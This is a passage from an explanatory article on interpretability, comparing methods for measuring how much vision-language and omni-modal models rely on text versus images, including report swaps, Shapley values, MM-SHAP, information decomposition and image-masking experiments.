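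Counting changed answers also misses smaller effects. In a version with a slightly different prompt, swaps made with the report present flipped 4.7% of answers but moved the log-odds of "yes" by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials. An unchanged answer was often reasonable, because only 21% of the swaps changed the label for the question asked.

Those labels come from the text of radiology reports rather than a fresh reading of the X-rays, so a model that copies the report has an advantage over one that relies on the image. This makes it harder to claim that following the text is a mistake, but the swaps still show which input the model follows.

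Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues also blocked attention to the report's tokens from a chosen layer upwards, in 400 cases. When the block started in the early layers, the answers became nearly as sensitive to the X-ray as they were without any report. Starting the block at layer 32 of 62 or later had no such effect, presumably because the report's information had already moved to other tokens. An attention share averaged over all 62 layers would still include attention to the report in the upper half, although that attention made no difference in this test.

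### Shapley values for two modalities

Swapping or removing the image but keeping the report measures only what the image adds beyond the report. Shapley values also count what the image contributes without the report. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game fairly among its players. In machine learning the players are the inputs, and the winnings can be the model's accuracy or the probability it gives an output.

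Let $v(S)$ be the score when the model has only the inputs in $S$. An analyst can add the image $I$ before the text $T$ or after it, and the image's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in these two orders:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\big[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(T,I) - v(T)\big]$$

The Shapley values for GPT-5 can be calculated from the accuracies in the table above, using 0.50, the accuracy of guessing, for the case with neither input. The image adds 0.67 − 0.50 = 0.17 when it comes first and nothing when it comes after the text, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.085. The text's value is 0.245. The two values sum to 0.33, the gain from 0.50 to 0.83.

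For Qwen-2 VL, the image's Shapley value is 0.005 and the text's is 0.305. Swapping or removing the image barely affected either Qwen-2 VL or GPT-5, and neither test showed a difference between them. But given only an X-ray, GPT-5 can get part of the answer, while Qwen-2 VL does no better than chance.

Shapley values have a blind spot of their own, which two invented models make plain.

| | Neither input | Text only | Image only | Both | Loss from removing either one | Shapley value of each |
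|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs repeat each other | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Inputs work only together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

When the inputs repeat each other, each looks dispensable, although removing both would lower performance by 0.4. When they help only in combination, each looks responsible for the entire gain. The Shapley values are the same in both cases. They split the gain equally because of a rule that interchangeable inputs should get equal credit. The convention is sensible, but no experiment could show that one input supplied more of a joint effect than the other.

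### MM-SHAP and its text shares

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, turned Shapley values into a modality share. They treat each text token and each image patch as a player, and use the model's output score, such as the probability that a caption matches a picture. With $n$ players in the set $N$, the value of player $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

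To take a player out, they replace a text token with a mask marker or set a patch's pixels to zero. There are $2^n$ possible subsets, so they estimate the values from a random sample of $2n+1$. The text share is then

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j\in \text{text}}|\phi_j| + \sum_{j\in \text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

and the image has the rest.

They avoided accuracy because it can miss an input that the model uses. Suppose a model correctly classifies a caption about a cat as not matching a picture of a dog. If someone deletes the picture, the model will probably still output "no match", so a test based on accuracy would make the picture look irrelevant. They also rejected attention, partly because it shows only how much a token is mixed in, not whether the token raises or lowers the score.

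The VALSE benchmark tests whether a model notices one altered phrase in a caption. The average text share on it was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and 56% to 62% for four versions of ALBEF, so the models didn't all rely more on the same modality.

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended the method to models that generate text. The table gives results on 100 questions about photographs from VQA and 100 examples of a task in which the model chooses which of two captions fits a picture.

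| Model | VQA accuracy | Text share, VQA answer | Text share, explanation of the answer | Caption-choice accuracy | Text share, caption choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 72% | 87% | 63% | 99% | 88% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 39% | 97% | 69% | 100% | 96% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 61% | 89% | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86% | 85% | 83% | 100% | 87% |

Text dominates every answer by this measure. But an input's share of absolute effects can differ widely from its share of accuracy. In the caption task, a model without the picture would mostly have to guess and would score around 50%. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral scored 100%, so the picture accounts for nearly all of its success above chance, yet the image share is 4%. The wording of the prompt probably explains much of the difference. The prompt ends with "The correct answer is: (", and without such cues the model might not produce an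 option letter at all. Those words strongly affect the probability of "A" without helping the model decide between A and B.

Summing absolute values also counts effects that cancel out. If two text tokens change a score by +0.3 and −0.3 and the image changes it by +0.2, the text share is 75%, although the text as a whole changes nothing. For the same reason, the share depends on how finely the analyst divides each input. A patch with no net effect may split into two smaller patches with effects of +0.1 and −0.1. Parcalabescu and Frank reduce this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text, but the share then depends partly on the chosen grid, much as the Modality Dominance Index depends on the number of tokens.

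The measure also does not depend on whether an answer is right. On VALSE, the correlation between the text share and accuracy was about 0.02 for most models and tasks. One version of ALBEF rejected every caption and still had a text share of 62%. The measure can therefore be used on models that fail a task, but a balanced share does not indicate good performance.

For longer outputs, Parcalabescu and Frank average each input token's positive and negative effects over the generated words before they take absolute values, so opposite effects can again cancel. An input that raises the probability of one word and lowers that of the next by the same proportion gets a score of zero. They interpret the lower text shares for explanations as greater use of the image. This is plausible, but cancellation among the text tokens could produce some of the change.

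Other measures can rank the modalities differently for the same model. LXMERT answered 72.5% of VQA questions correctly with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the text. The large drop without text is unsurprising because the model no longer receives the question. The Perceptual Score, which measures the accuracy lost when a random input replaces the real one, was 41.6 for text and 32.5 for the image. MM-SHAP gave text a 51.5% share. On VALSE, LXMERT's text share of 42% would make it a mainly visual model, so the ranking depends on the task as well as the measure.

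### Unique, shared and joint information

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, try to keep repeated and joint effects apart. They use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two inputs carry about an output into four parts:

$$I(X_T, X_I; Y) = R + U_T + U_I + S$$

$R$ is redundant information, available from either input. $U_T$ and $U_I$ are unique to the text and the image, and $S$ is synergy, available only from both together. If the output is 1 when exactly one of two random binary inputs is 1, neither input alone gives any information about the output, so all the information is synergy. If the inputs are copies of each other, all the information is redundant. Shapley values could not distinguish these two situations.

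To apply this to a model, Amit and colleagues group its text, image and output vectors into clusters and estimate the four parts from how often the clusters occur together. But the share they report for text is only

$$C_T = \frac{U_T}{U_T + U_I}$$

This share leaves out the redundant and synergistic parts. In both simple cases above, the unique parts are zero, so the share is undefined. A share of 50% could also come from two tiny, equal unique parts alongside a large amount of synergy.

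By this measure, nearly all the text shares across four models and five benchmarks fall between 48% and 61%. LLaVA-1.5-7B has a text share of 59% on VQA, far below the 87% that MM-SHAP gives BakLLaVA, which has the same architecture but a different language model.

A check with meaningless text raises doubts about that narrow range. When Amit and colleagues replaced the text with "Lorem ipsum" filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. The filler still received more than half of the credit, which makes the share hard to accept as a measure of useful information. Adding noise to the image slightly raised the image's share, from 42.6% to 44.9%. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are sensitive to noise in the model's vectors.

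### Text, pictures and sound in conflict

The clinical swaps suggest that models rely more on text than on images. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, found the opposite in omni-modal models, which accept text, images and sound. Each of 1,000 examples combined a picture, a sound and a short statement such as "the bird is squawking", each from a different category. The model had to choose which of three labels, one for each input, best described the example's main subject.

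Eight of the ten models chose the picture's label in more than half of cases. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% and the statement's label in 7%. The other two, Qwen3-Omni and Ming-Lite-Omni 1.5, each chose the statement's label in 52%. No model chose the sound's label in more than about a fifth of cases.

Yan and colleagues describe this as a shift from the text dominance of earlier vision-language models. The clinical results suggest that the task matters more than the model's generation. Gemini 3 Pro is closely related to the models whose answers more often matched the picture, yet its answers matched the text in more than 80% of cases where the text and an X-ray conflicted. The text in those cases came from a patient's medical record and the X-ray was hard to interpret, whereas the omni-modal test paired one short sentence with a picture of something like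 an animal or a vehicle.

Which input a model followed also depended on the other inputs. Without the sound, all ten models followed the picture rather than the statement, including the two that had followed the statement when the sound was present. A single ranking of modalities therefore can't describe even one model on one kind of example.

This is consistent with a finding that most attention goes to text. An attention share usually counts the question, the answer options and the instructions as text, and the model has to process all of them to answer. In the conflict test, "text" means only the one statement. A model could put 90% of its attention on text tokens and still follow the picture every time. The two methods would conflict only if someone took the attention share as a prediction of which input the model follows.

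The test forces a model to choose between inputs that contradict each other, but inputs in ordinary use mostly agree, and the model may then combine them. The test also has no right answer, so a preference for the picture isn't a sign of better judgement.

### Removing most of the image

Deleting part of an input can understate how much a model uses it, because the rest may be enough for the task. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted random image tokens and tested models on POPE's questions about objects. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B by only about 3%, but with no image both models scored 50%, which is chance. Someone who deleted only some of the tokens could wrongly conclude that the models hardly used the image.

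Part of the explanation is that the image encoder has already mixed information between patches before the tokens are deleted, so the surviving tokens can hold information about the deleted ones. Accuracy fell much more when Lan and colleagues blacked out the picture itself before encoding. The table gives accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Full image | 75% blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
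| POPE | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| A-OKVQA | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| MME | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Lan and colleagues call the two sets of results qualitatively similar and conclude that accuracy is insensitive to visual damage. But on POPE, the score fell by 18 points with the blacked-out pictures, which is 41% of the model's advantage over having no image. This drop is compatible with their broader point that a model can often answer from the general scene, and it suggests that the 3% figure is a poor guide to how much of the picture the model needs.

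More precise removals also gave different results on different benchmarks. Lan and colleagues took pictures where the right answer had been yes and masked the object the question was about. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of yes answers fell from 97% to 87% on POPE and from 74% to 48% on MME. A mask leaves the object's outline and surroundings, which may give the answer away. But when they replaced the object with an unrelated one, the model still said the original object was there 63% of the time.

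How an experimenter removes an input also matters, because the model has rarely trained on anything like the altered input. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" as a possible answer. Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78% of questions when noise made up three quarters of the image, for 9% when three quarters was black, and never when there was no image. Qwen3-VL-32B gave similar figures of 81%, 5% and 0%. Shapley values have the same problem, because MM-SHAP runs a model on many partly masked inputs and uses a fully masked input as its baseline.
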